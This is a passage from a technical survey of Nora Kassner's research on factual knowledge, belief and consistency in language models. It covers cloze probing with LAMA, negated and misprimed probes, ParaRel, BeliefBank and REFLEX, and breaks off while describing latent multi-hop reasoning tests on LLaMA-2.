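# Nora Kassner's research on belief, consistency and knowledge in language models

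## Testing what language models know with fill-in-the-blank questions, 2019 to 2021

Nora Kassner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on knowledge and reasoning in language models, neural networks that learn to predict missing or following words in text. She studies what knowledge these models contain, whether their answers are consistent with each other, and whether they can combine two facts without writing out the steps. Nearly all her papers are joint work. She did her doctorate at LMU Munich under Hinrich Schütze, with internships at the Allen Institute for AI and Meta, and worked at Meta AI before DeepMind. Her thesis, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models* (Kassner, 2025), collects eight of her papers. She submitted it in September 2024 and defended it in August 2025.

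The earliest of this work concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned mainly by predicting words that a training program had hidden at random in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers. Successive layers mix those numbers with the numbers for the surrounding words, and the last layer turns the result at the hidden position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The program then adjusts the network's weights (340 million in the larger version) to make the hidden word slightly more probable. After training on enough sentences about France, the network can predict "France" in "Paris is the capital of [MASK]", although nobody entered that fact directly and it isn't stored in any single place. Kassner describes the storage as diffuse, which makes a fact hard to inspect, correct or keep up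 to date.

### How LAMA turns a fact into a blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to find out how many facts a language model holds. A knowledge base is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation, the researchers wrote one sentence template by hand, put in the subject and blanked out the object, which gives "Dante was born in [MASK]". The model, with no extra training for the task, then ranked about 21,000 candidate words by how well they filled the blank. The researchers counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right object first. This kind of question is called a cloze probe, and they named their collection LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis.

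BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of 34,039 facts from T-REx, a set drawn from the public database Wikidata. A conventional system that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%, but the researchers helped it considerably by giving it sentences that expressed the facts and matching the names for it. BERT did best (74.5%) on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, such as capitals, and much worse (24.3%) on many-to-many relations, such as shared borders. Its overall score is less impressive compared with the 22% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation.

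Petroni and colleagues themselves recognized that BERT might produce the right city without understanding the sentence, just because the city's name often appears near the person's name in Wikipedia.

### Negation and misprimes

Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested that suspicion in two ways in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2020. First, they inserted "not" or "cannot" by hand into the LAMA templates and questions, so that "Birds can [MASK]" was paired with "Birds cannot [MASK]". This produced 42,867 negated questions. They gave both versions of each question to five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, two versions of an older design called ELMo, and Transformer-XL, which predicts each word from the words before it.

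The same word should not complete both sentences in a pair. Overlap is the share of pairs in which the same word ranked first for both sentences. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two full rankings of candidate words, with 1 meaning an identical order.

| Questions | Rank correlation, BERT-large | Overlap, BERT-large | Overlap, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 0.883 | 20.1% | 11.2% to 47.1% |
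| Date of birth (Google-RE) | 0.568 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 21.9% |
| Place of death (Google-RE) | 0.870 | 13.2% | 1.4% to 80.7% |
| One-to-one relations (T-REx) | 0.472 | 22.7% | 22.7% to 88.7% |
| Many-to-one relations (T-REx) | 0.848 | 45.0% | 45.0% to 89.4% |
| Many-to-many relations (T-REx) | 0.889 | 54.2% | 44.2% to 80.5% |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 0.886 | 31.3% | 31.3% to 63.5% |
| Reworded quiz questions (SQuAD) | 0.865 | 41.9% | 41.9% to 62.0% |

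All the models handled negation poorly, though BERT did best. For both versions of ELMo, the correlation between the answer rankings for a question and its negation was at least 0.9 in every row of the results. A reviewer wondered whether high correlations meant much when they were high everywhere, so Kassner and Schütze also compared questions about different people, such as where Einstein and where Newton came from. Changing the person generally lowered the correlation between BERT's rankings significantly more than negating the question did, except for one-to-one relations and dates of birth.

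Overlap counts contradictions, but the negative statement in a contradiction can still be true. If BERT wrongly says that someone was born in Paris, for example, then "not born in Paris" is true. Low overlap also doesn't prove that a model handled negation correctly. Overlap was tiny for dates of birth because the negated pattern is so rare in text that the models often filled the blank with nonsense. In a few cases the answers did change sensibly. For "The capital of X is not [MASK]", the top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which is how real sentences of that form tend to continue.

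The second test borrowed the idea of priming from psychology, where a first stimulus (the prime) can influence the response to a second. Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word, or misprime, and a question mark before the probe, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". BERT-large, which had answered "fly" without the misprime, now answered "talk". They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and any drop was due to the misprime. They tested four kinds of misprime. For "Munich is located in [MASK]", the first kind was a random word, such as "Dinosaurs?", and the second was a wrong answer of the right type, such as "Somalia?". The third and most misleading kind was a near miss, such as "Prussia?", which BERT had ranked high but given a clearly lower probability than the right answer. The fourth kind put 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.",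 between the near miss and the question.

| Questions BERT-large had answered correctly | Random word | Wrong answer of the right type | Near miss | Near miss, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth (386) | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Date of birth (25) | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Place of death (88) | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| One-to-one (661) | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
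| Many-to-one (7,034) | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Many-to-many (2,774) | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Common sense (146) | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Quiz questions (51) | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

*Percentage points of accuracy lost, by kind of misprime.*

Adding one stray word made BERT miss nearly every birthplace it had previously answered correctly. The test is arguably hard on BERT, because text often repeats words, and favouring a recent word makes sense for a network trained to fill in missing ones. But this tendency fits Kassner and Schütze's conclusion that BERT answered mostly by matching the question to similar sentences, in its training text or just before the blank, and less by recalling learned facts.

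Kassner and Schütze tested whether BERT could learn negation at all by training one from scratch on an artificial language of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad", with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites. For 70% of the subjects, the training text included both the positive and the negative sentences. For the rest it included only one kind, and the model was tested on supplying the other. It reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen and got about 20% of the unseen ones right. They then finetuned it, training it further on labelled examples to classify sentences as true or false, and it scored 100% on unseen sentences. The artificial language is much more regular than English, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how the model would handle real facts. But it indicates that the problem lies in what gap-filling teaches, since the same network learned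 the distinction from labelled examples.

### Paraphrases and other languages

Negation reverses a question's meaning. The next two studies changed the wording but kept the meaning the same, so the model should clearly give the same answer each time.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrased templates for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on [MASK]" and "Homeland originally aired on [MASK]" should both produce the answer Showtime. Yanai Elazar had the original idea, and Kassner helped build the dataset and designed the training experiment described below. Consistency is the share of template pairs for a relation that produce the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If three of four phrasings give NBC for a series and the fourth gives ABC, three of the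 six pairs agree and consistency is 50%. To make the task easier, the researchers restricted the models' answers to plausible objects for the relation, such as cities for a birthplace.

BERT-large was the most consistent model, at 61.1%. It got 48.1% of facts right with the original LAMA template, but only 29.5% right under every phrasing. Its consistency varied by relation, from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership, and was higher for facts it could produce at all (65.2%) than for the others (48.1%). Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always names the relation's most common object is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

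Could training fix this? The researchers added a penalty for disagreement. Write $Q_n$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers under phrasing $n$. The penalty sums, over all pairs of phrasings, how far the two sets of probabilities lie apart, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the distance from one distribution to another) in both directions:

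$$L_c = \sum_{n<m} D_{KL}(Q_n \| Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \| Q_n)$$

Training then minimises $\lambda L_c + L_{MLM}$, where the second term is the ordinary gap-filling loss and λ sets the balance between the two. After training on three relations, BERT-base improved on 25 others, with consistency rising by 5.8 points to 64.0% and accuracy by 1.8 points to 47.4%. Part of the gain in consistency came from further gap-filling training on the same templates, which raised it from 58.2% to 60.9% without the penalty. With the penalty alone, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, so the network's answers were more consistent but mostly wrong. The gain did not carry over to a reading-comprehension test with paraphrased questions, where the retrained model did no better than the original. ParaRel stayed in use longer than the training method, partly because researchers later used it to check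 edits to a model's knowledge.

In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) translated LAMA into 53 languages and used it to test mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. mBERT's answers varied with the language of the question, which suggests that it did not hold a single version of each fact and express it in different languages. When asked which country various things came from, it most often answered Italy in Italian, Germany in German, the Netherlands in Dutch and Japan in English. In 32 of the 53 languages, its accuracy was less than 60% of its English accuracy on the same facts.

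Bad translation could explain some of this, since the templates came from Google Translate. But the machine translations scored about one point higher than another team's human translations on 14 shared languages. Choosing the most common answer across languages raised mBERT's accuracy from 35.0% (asked in English) to 41.1%, above the 38.5% of the English-only BERT. So the mistakes differed from language to language, and mBERT contained many right answers that the English questions failed to bring out. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended ParaRel to 45 languages and found much lower consistency outside English.

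### What a correct answer proves

The voting result supports Petroni and colleagues' original argument that a cloze score is a lower bound on what a model knows. They wrote one template per relation, and another might have worked better. A model can also complete a sentence sensibly without answering the intended question, as in Kassner's example, "Paris is the capital of fashion". A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. But the argument also tacitly assumes that a right answer proves knowledge, and this is the assumption Kassner and her co-authors challenged most strongly.

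In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) compared BERT with a much simpler technology. A static embedding is one fixed list of numbers per word, placed so that words from similar contexts lie close together. To answer "Paris is the capital of [MASK]", their program took the embedding for "Paris" and picked the nearest country from a list, without using the words "is the capital of". It scored 41.2% on LAMA's T-REx questions, while BERT, choosing from the same list, scored 39.6%. On a harder subset without easily guessed names, the gap grew to 2.7 points.

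Despite this result, Dufter and colleagues say that BERT may still be the better model for the task. Limiting the answers to a list of countries helps static embeddings more, because BERT is already good at working out that the answer should be a country. The embeddings also needed a far larger vocabulary to win. BERT builds names out of some 30,000 word pieces, and with that same vocabulary the embeddings scored only 26.9%. They were still behind BERT with 250,000 entries, moved slightly ahead with 500,000 (39.9%) and reached 41.2% with a million. The comparison does, however, weaken the inference from a high score to knowledge. The embedding method ignores the relation in the question, so it cannot tell a birthplace from a place of death when the candidate cities are the same. A benchmark on which it wins therefore does not measure whether a model can make that distinction.

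That leaves open whether BERT works by association or only gets the scores that an associative model would get. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to settle this by investigating what in the training text causes a model's answers. They considered three shortcuts. A model might repeat a memorised sentence, give the object that most often accompanies the phrasing ("was born in") regardless of the subject, or give the object that most often accompanies the subject regardless of the phrasing. A model using the last shortcut would answer "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together.

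The clean experiment would be to change the counts in the training text and train again, which costs too much. They estimated the effect from existing data instead. First they drew a graph of what they took to influence what: facts in the world shape which names occur together, these shape the text, and the text shapes the model. The graph shows which other factors $Z$ could produce a misleading correlation between a statistic $X$ and an answer $Y$. Holding those factors fixed and averaging over them gives the effect of setting $X$ by hand:

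$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The researchers found significant effects of the shortcuts across the 32 models they examined. Their estimate depends on a graph they drew up by discussion among themselves, and a missing arrow would bias it. Association can also be a reasonable basis for an answer when a model has no information about a person. Rome, for example, would be a reasonable guess at the birthplace of an unknown physicist called Enrico Fermi. This mostly does not apply here, because the facts came from Wikipedia, which the models had been trained on. The results suggest that some correct answers on LAMA reflected knowledge and others were good guesses, and that the score cannot separate them.

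### Consistency since BERT

All of these figures describe models that are now out of date, and even at the time there were signs that the failures were not permanent. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) noted that supervised training made BERT's answers much more robust to distractors and negation. Later models receive a great deal of such training. In a November 2023 talk, *Structured Knowledge in Language Models*, Kassner summed up the position on negation as "Enormous progress but still not solved".

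Models that write out their reasoning before they answer still show something like mispriming. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee, Kassner and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant or misleading passages into that reasoning. The models could identify most of these passages as unhelpful when asked to judge them, but when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning, they tended to continue from them, and accuracy dropped significantly. Larger models often recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant insertions, so scale alone does not seem to fix the problem.

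In the most recent broad measurement, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeats and variants. The nearest equivalent for BERT-large is its fall from 48.1% to 29.5% on ParaRel. The improvement is clearly large, though the scores aren't directly comparable because ParaRel uses a different task and more phrasings per question.

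Wording may not explain much of the remaining gap. Four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 89% of the time, so random errors could account for most of the drop. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, which is a poor test of factual knowledge. Neither this exam nor the study of unhelpful thoughts pairs facts with their negations or compares answers across languages, so neither can show how much of the specific trouble Kassner and her colleagues found in BERT remains in the models of 2026.

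## Making a model's answers consistent: BeliefBank and REFLEX, 2021 to 2023

Negations and paraphrases test one fact at a time, but a model can also contradict itself across several facts. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example in which a question-answering model said that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. To prevent such contradictions, Kassner and her colleagues built a system around the unchanged language model that stores its answers and changes the ones that clash. In 2023, a follow-up system called REFLEX replaced the human-written rules in BeliefBank with rules that the model generates itself.

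### What counts as a belief

Both papers call the model's answers "beliefs", because "knowledge" would imply that the answers are true. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) say that a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. In her thesis, Kassner also counts statements that the model generates as beliefs, and adds that the anthropomorphism "should not be taken too literally".

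Philosophers have other criteria for belief, but this one is easy to meet and a program can check it. By this standard, a model that answers "yes" to "Are eagles birds?" believes that eagles are birds, even if it then denies that eagles lay eggs. The 2023 paper mentions that a stricter version could also require "yes" to paraphrases ("Is an eagle a type of bird?") and to implications. BeliefBank had described roughly this stricter standard as what we should expect from a system with beliefs. An early draft of BeliefBank, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), also said that a system can meet it to a greater or lesser degree, much as people don't always act on the beliefs they profess.

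To measure how well the beliefs fit together, the researchers used rules of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A rule applies when the model accepts its condition, and the model violates it by not accepting the conclusion as well:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of violated rules}}{\text{number of applicable rules}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \tau$$

Suppose a model answers that a poodle is a dog, has a tail and is a bird. Three rules apply: dogs have tails, dogs are not birds, and birds are not dogs. The model violates the last two, so τ is 2/3 and consistency is 1/3. As with ParaRel, consistency alone proves little, because a model that answered "no" to everything would violate none of these rules.

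Kassner distinguishes two notions of consistency, depending on whether the rules come from people or from the model. BeliefBank measures consistency with rules that come from people. Given the rule that dogs have tails, a model that says a poodle is a dog should also say that a poodle has a tail, whether or not it accepts the rule. REFLEX measures self-consistency, which is whether the model's answers agree with its own reasons. A model can be self-consistent and still wrong, for example if it accepts "birds have wings", "a poodle is a bird" and "poodles have wings".

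### How BeliefBank repairs answers

BeliefBank uses the language model Macaw, a question-answering version of Google's T5 with about 770 million parameters. Macaw answers "yes" or "no" to questions such as "Is a swallow a fish?" and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. BeliefBank stores each sentence with its answer and confidence.

The researchers then supplied 2,612 rules. Of these, 1,836 were implications selected by hand from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. The other 776 were 388 pairs of exclusion rules, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and the reverse, based on the assumption that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy exclude each other. The researchers also added weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", so that the system could not remove every clash by denying that an animal belonged to any species.

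A weighted MaxSAT solver then searches for the set of true/false labels with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a rule adds that rule's weight to the total, and overturning an answer adds the model's confidence in that answer. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose Macaw labels "a swallow is a bird" true with confidence 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" true with confidence 0.6, and each of the two exclusion rules has a weight of 1.0.

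| Answers after the repair | Penalty for broken rules | Penalty for overturned answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and fish | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fish only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bird only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The solver therefore drops "fish". A model's confidence and a rule's weight have no natural common unit, so in the real system the researchers used 1,072 facts about seven separate animals and plants to scale the confidences and set the rule weights.

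With more rules, one answer can support another. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. It also answered that a pine is a tree, so dropping "plant" would have broken several other rules, and the solver correctly dropped "vertebrate" instead.

The other mechanism, feedback, puts some of the model's earlier answers before a new question. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the question was preceded by its earlier answer "a swallow is not a fish". The system uses the rules to choose the three earlier answers about the same animal that would clash most with a "yes" or a "no". Kassner and colleagues could only speculate about why feedback helps, since the information came from Macaw itself. They suggested that it might draw the model's attention to the relevant facts, or settle an ambiguity such as whether "swallow" means the bird.

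### What the repairs achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, asking about them in ten batches. They scored its answers by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements that receive a "yes". Most of the statements were false, so a model could have scored well on plain accuracy by always answering "no".

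| System, after all ten batches | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random earlier answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With the most relevant earlier answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With the solver and the most relevant earlier answers | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver accounted for most of the gain. Its high consistency is expected, because it minimises violations of the same rules used to measure consistency. The rise in F1 is more informative, but the labels used to calculate it also depend on those rules. The researchers labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, then used the rules to derive the rest. A system that follows the rules will therefore tend to match these labels, even where a rule has exceptions.

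The method also suited Macaw's errors, which were mostly false "yes" answers, the kind that exclusion rules are good at catching. Macaw answered "yes" to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it answered "yes" to "a poodle is a bathroom". The improvement is real within this small domain, but much of it plausibly came from information people had put into the rules.

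The system also improved over successive batches. With both mechanisms, F1 rose from 72.4 after the first batch to 86.6 after the last, while Macaw alone stayed at around 69. When a person corrected the bad beliefs after the first batch (about six on average), final F1 and consistency each rose by another 2 points, beyond the gain from the corrected answers themselves.

Both mechanisms could also turn right answers into wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked these features to cats. A strong rule supported the original answer, but penalties add up, so breaking three rules weighted 0.4 each carries a larger total penalty than breaking one weighted 1.0. With feedback, Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog after an earlier mistake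 had put "a poodle is not a mammal" into the context. This resembles the mispriming of BERT. Feedback depends on the same sensitivity to preceding text, so it can spread errors from earlier answers as well as improve later ones.

### REFLEX and the model's own reasons

People have to write BeliefBank's rules, which is manageable for animals and plants but not for questions in general. REFLEX gets its rules from the model itself, Entailer, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. Oyvind Tafjord and Peter Clark, who both worked on REFLEX, had earlier trained Entailer with Bhavana Dalvi to generate reasons for a statement and judge whether those reasons hold.

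Given a multiple-choice question, such as whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it colder, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts Entailer for reasons that would make it true. For "heating ice will leave a puddle", Entailer generated "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "melting will result in a puddle". REFLEX then queries Entailer on whether each reason is true and whether the reasons together imply the statement, because a model can generate a plausible reason that it labels false when queried. The system repeats the process for each reason, up to five levels deep.

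The result is a belief graph, a network of statements that the model accepts or rejects and the rules that connect them. REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, a rule that exactly one of the two should be true, and a rule that one of the answer options should be right. A graph contains over 350 statements and rules on average. Building one takes at least ten seconds per question, or several minutes if the calls to the model run one after another.

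In the ice example, Entailer accepted both reasons and accepted that they implied the puddle, but rejected the puddle itself. REFLEX looks for the cheapest way out of such conflicts by minimising

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{\text{overturned answers}} c_s + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} c_r$$

where $c_s$ is the model's adjusted confidence in an answer and $c_r$ the adjusted confidence in a rule. Here the solver changed the puddle statement to true, which gave the right answer. In other cases it overturned a reason or broke the rule. REFLEX then removes the broken rules and presents the remaining graph as its explanation.

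Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions that typically need some reasoning, without training it on any of them.

| Questions | Consistency, Entailer alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, Entailer alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

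REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. The largest change in accuracy, on OBQA, was about five questions. The rules about negation contributed most to consistency. On a development set, removing them lowered it from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the rules that Entailer generated lowered it only to 93.8%. So a good part of the inconsistency REFLEX repaired came from the 11-billion-parameter model giving incompatible answers about a statement and its negation.

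The researchers also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. When asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, for example, the system chose a lung because the graph had no rule that a person can live with only one. In about as many questions, the solver failed to correct wrong beliefs. Wrong rules, ambiguous statements and questions with more than one valid answer each played a part in roughly 10%. One wrong rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

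The paper describes the explanations as faithful, meaning that they accurately represent how the whole system reached its answer. This is true by construction because REFLEX chooses its answer from the repaired graph. Kassner and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how the language model reasons internally. For example, the graph shows that Entailer accepted "heating ice will cause the ice to melt", but not how the network produced that answer. The repairs don't change the network either, so Entailer would still reject the puddle if asked about it directly. The paper lists model editing and further training as possible ways to write the repairs back into the network.

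### Why accuracy rose in BeliefBank but not in REFLEX

Kassner attributes the difficulty to noise. The people who chose BeliefBank's rules checked that they were true, so an answer that conflicted with a rule was usually wrong. In REFLEX, the same fallible model produces both the rules and the answers, so the rule may be wrong instead. The solver can make the rules and answers agree without establishing which are correct.

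This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it, and the experiments differ in other ways. BeliefBank counted every false "yes" as an error. REFLEX was compared with Entailer, which chose the option it was most confident in. Entailer might judge it true that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, but it still had to pick one of them, so some contradictions never lowered its score. BeliefBank's answer key also came partly from its own rules.

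Work by another group suggests that accuracy can improve without human rules. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced ConCoRD in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. It takes its rules from a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If a model answers "Tbilisi" when asked for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan, ConCoRD can detect the conflict and change the lower-confidence answer to "Kabul". On the BeliefBank questions, it raised Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. The human rules gave slightly higher consistency (0.934) but a lower F1 (0.862). The set-up differed from the BeliefBank paper's, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

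Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting rules case by case and discarding the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly applying a fixed list, so a system can tolerate some unreliable rules if it can filter them out. But BeliefBank's sentences are very simple. When ConCoRD used a sentence from a reference document to correct answers to real search questions, F1 rose by only 1.4 to 1.9 points. The reliability of the rules probably matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote them, and reliable rules are harder to get for difficult questions.

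### Training consistency into the model

A solver adds computation to every question. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) instead used the rules during training, so the model needs no solver afterwards. Their method extends the idea behind the ParaRel penalty from paraphrases to logical rules.

Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower" and $p_2$ the probability it gives to "a daffodil is mortal". Only one combination breaks the rule: flower but not mortal. Treating the two answers as independent, its probability is $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the training penalty is

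$$L = -\log\bigl(1 - p_1(1 - p_2)\bigr)$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, the model assigns a probability of 0.63 to breaking the rule, and the penalty is about 0.99. Raising $p_2$ to 0.9 reduces the penalty to about 0.09. Lowering $p_1$ would also reduce it, but would teach the model that daffodils aren't flowers. The researchers therefore also tell the model which conditions are true, so that it can satisfy the rule only by accepting the conclusion.

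They trained Macaw on facts about seven animals and plants and tested it on the 85 others in BeliefBank. It reached an F1 of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.99, against 0.91 on both measures for ConCoRD. Ordinary training on the same facts reached an F1 of only 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "no" to nearly everything. With 75% of all the training facts, including conclusions as well as conditions, ordinary training did just as well (0.97 against 0.95). Training on rules is therefore mainly useful when labelled facts are scarce. The test used the same general rules as the training, so it shows that the model can apply them to new animals and plants, but not that it would follow new rules.

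Their later paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), extends the method to the Llama 2 family and to several kinds of rule at once. It also shows that the problem persists in a much larger model. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters classified an albatross as a virus, and answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

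### Evidence from newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Kassner and colleagues left testing REFLEX on models such as ChatGPT to future work. Some evidence suggests that newer models need such repairs less. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far evidence should shift a probability. Kassner likewise thinks that newer models make fewer obvious mistakes and that the remaining inconsistencies are subtler.

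Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test related beliefs more directly in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They took 995 questions that Qwen3, a model with 30 billion parameters, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Repeating a question is evidently a weak test of how firmly a model holds an answer.

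They then tested whether a model's answers to related questions predicted which facts survived. They scored each fact by multiplying the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its related questions. In a milder version of the test, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the third or so of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for those with the lowest. This supports the idea behind BeliefBank that related beliefs help indicate how secure an answer is. But the score counts correct answers, so it also reflects how much the model knows about a topic and can't show that agreement between the beliefs protects them.

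Xu and colleagues also tried to make new facts more robust by teaching an earlier Qwen model 100 facts it had got wrong and training it to keep its answer when related or irrelevant text came before the question. With misleading context, the model was right 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for the better of two more ordinary training methods. It was right 93.0% of the time without that context, so misleading context still made it lose about a third of the new facts.

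## Testing whether models combine facts internally, 2024 to 2026

REFLEX combines facts outside the language model, in a graph that people can read. A model may also combine facts inside the network while it computes a single answer, which is harder to observe. Kassner first studied whether models do this in 2020 and returned to the question in 2024, in papers led by Sohee Yang of University College London.

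### Learning rules from artificial facts

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, asked whether BERT can infer a fact that is not in its training text. This is hard to test with real text, which may contain the fact. So they trained BERT from scratch on artificial facts, short strings linking one invented name to another. They generated a separate training text for each of six logical rules, held back 10% of the facts that followed from the rule, and tested whether the model could supply them.

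| Rule | Equivalent in English | Held-back facts supplied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | Dogs are mammals, so dogs have hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
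| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

Composition is the only one of these rules that needs two facts, and BERT failed at it almost completely. Forgetting can't explain this, since the model reproduced over 99.9% of the facts it had seen in training. BERT learned composition once the researchers added facts that gave the names more context, so the failure did not come from a fixed limit of the network.

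The high scores also need careful interpretation, because BERT had learned to treat every relation as symmetric, including the half that the researchers had filled with random facts. It got the marriages right by applying this rule, which gives wrong answers for one-way relations such as "is the capital of". When the researchers added relations that were clearly one-way, BERT recognised only 14.9% of the held-back cases correctly.

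In her thesis, Kassner discusses this study as part of the question of how complete a model's knowledge is, because a model that could draw such inferences would have knowledge beyond what its training text states.

### Looking for the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya, Kassner and two colleagues (2024) moved from artificial facts to real ones, and from studying models' answers to studying what happens inside the network. Their main example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would answer this two-hop question by identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recalling that his mother was called Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which the prompt never names. A model might take the same two steps without writing them down, which is called latent reasoning, or it might have stored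 the final answer as a separate fact. The difference matters for knowledge editing, among other things, because correcting one fact can only change the answers that the model derives from it.

The researchers built a dataset called TwoHopFact from Wikidata, with 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". They used it to test Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

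For the first hop, they measured how strongly the network represents the bridge entity when it reaches the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their entity recall score at layer $l$ is

$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^l)\,W_U\bigr)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^l$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ produces at that point in the prompt. The matrix $W_U$ normally comes after the last layer and turns that layer's list into a score for every vocabulary entry. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The formula therefore gives the log probability that the model would write "Stevie" next if the network stopped at layer $l$.

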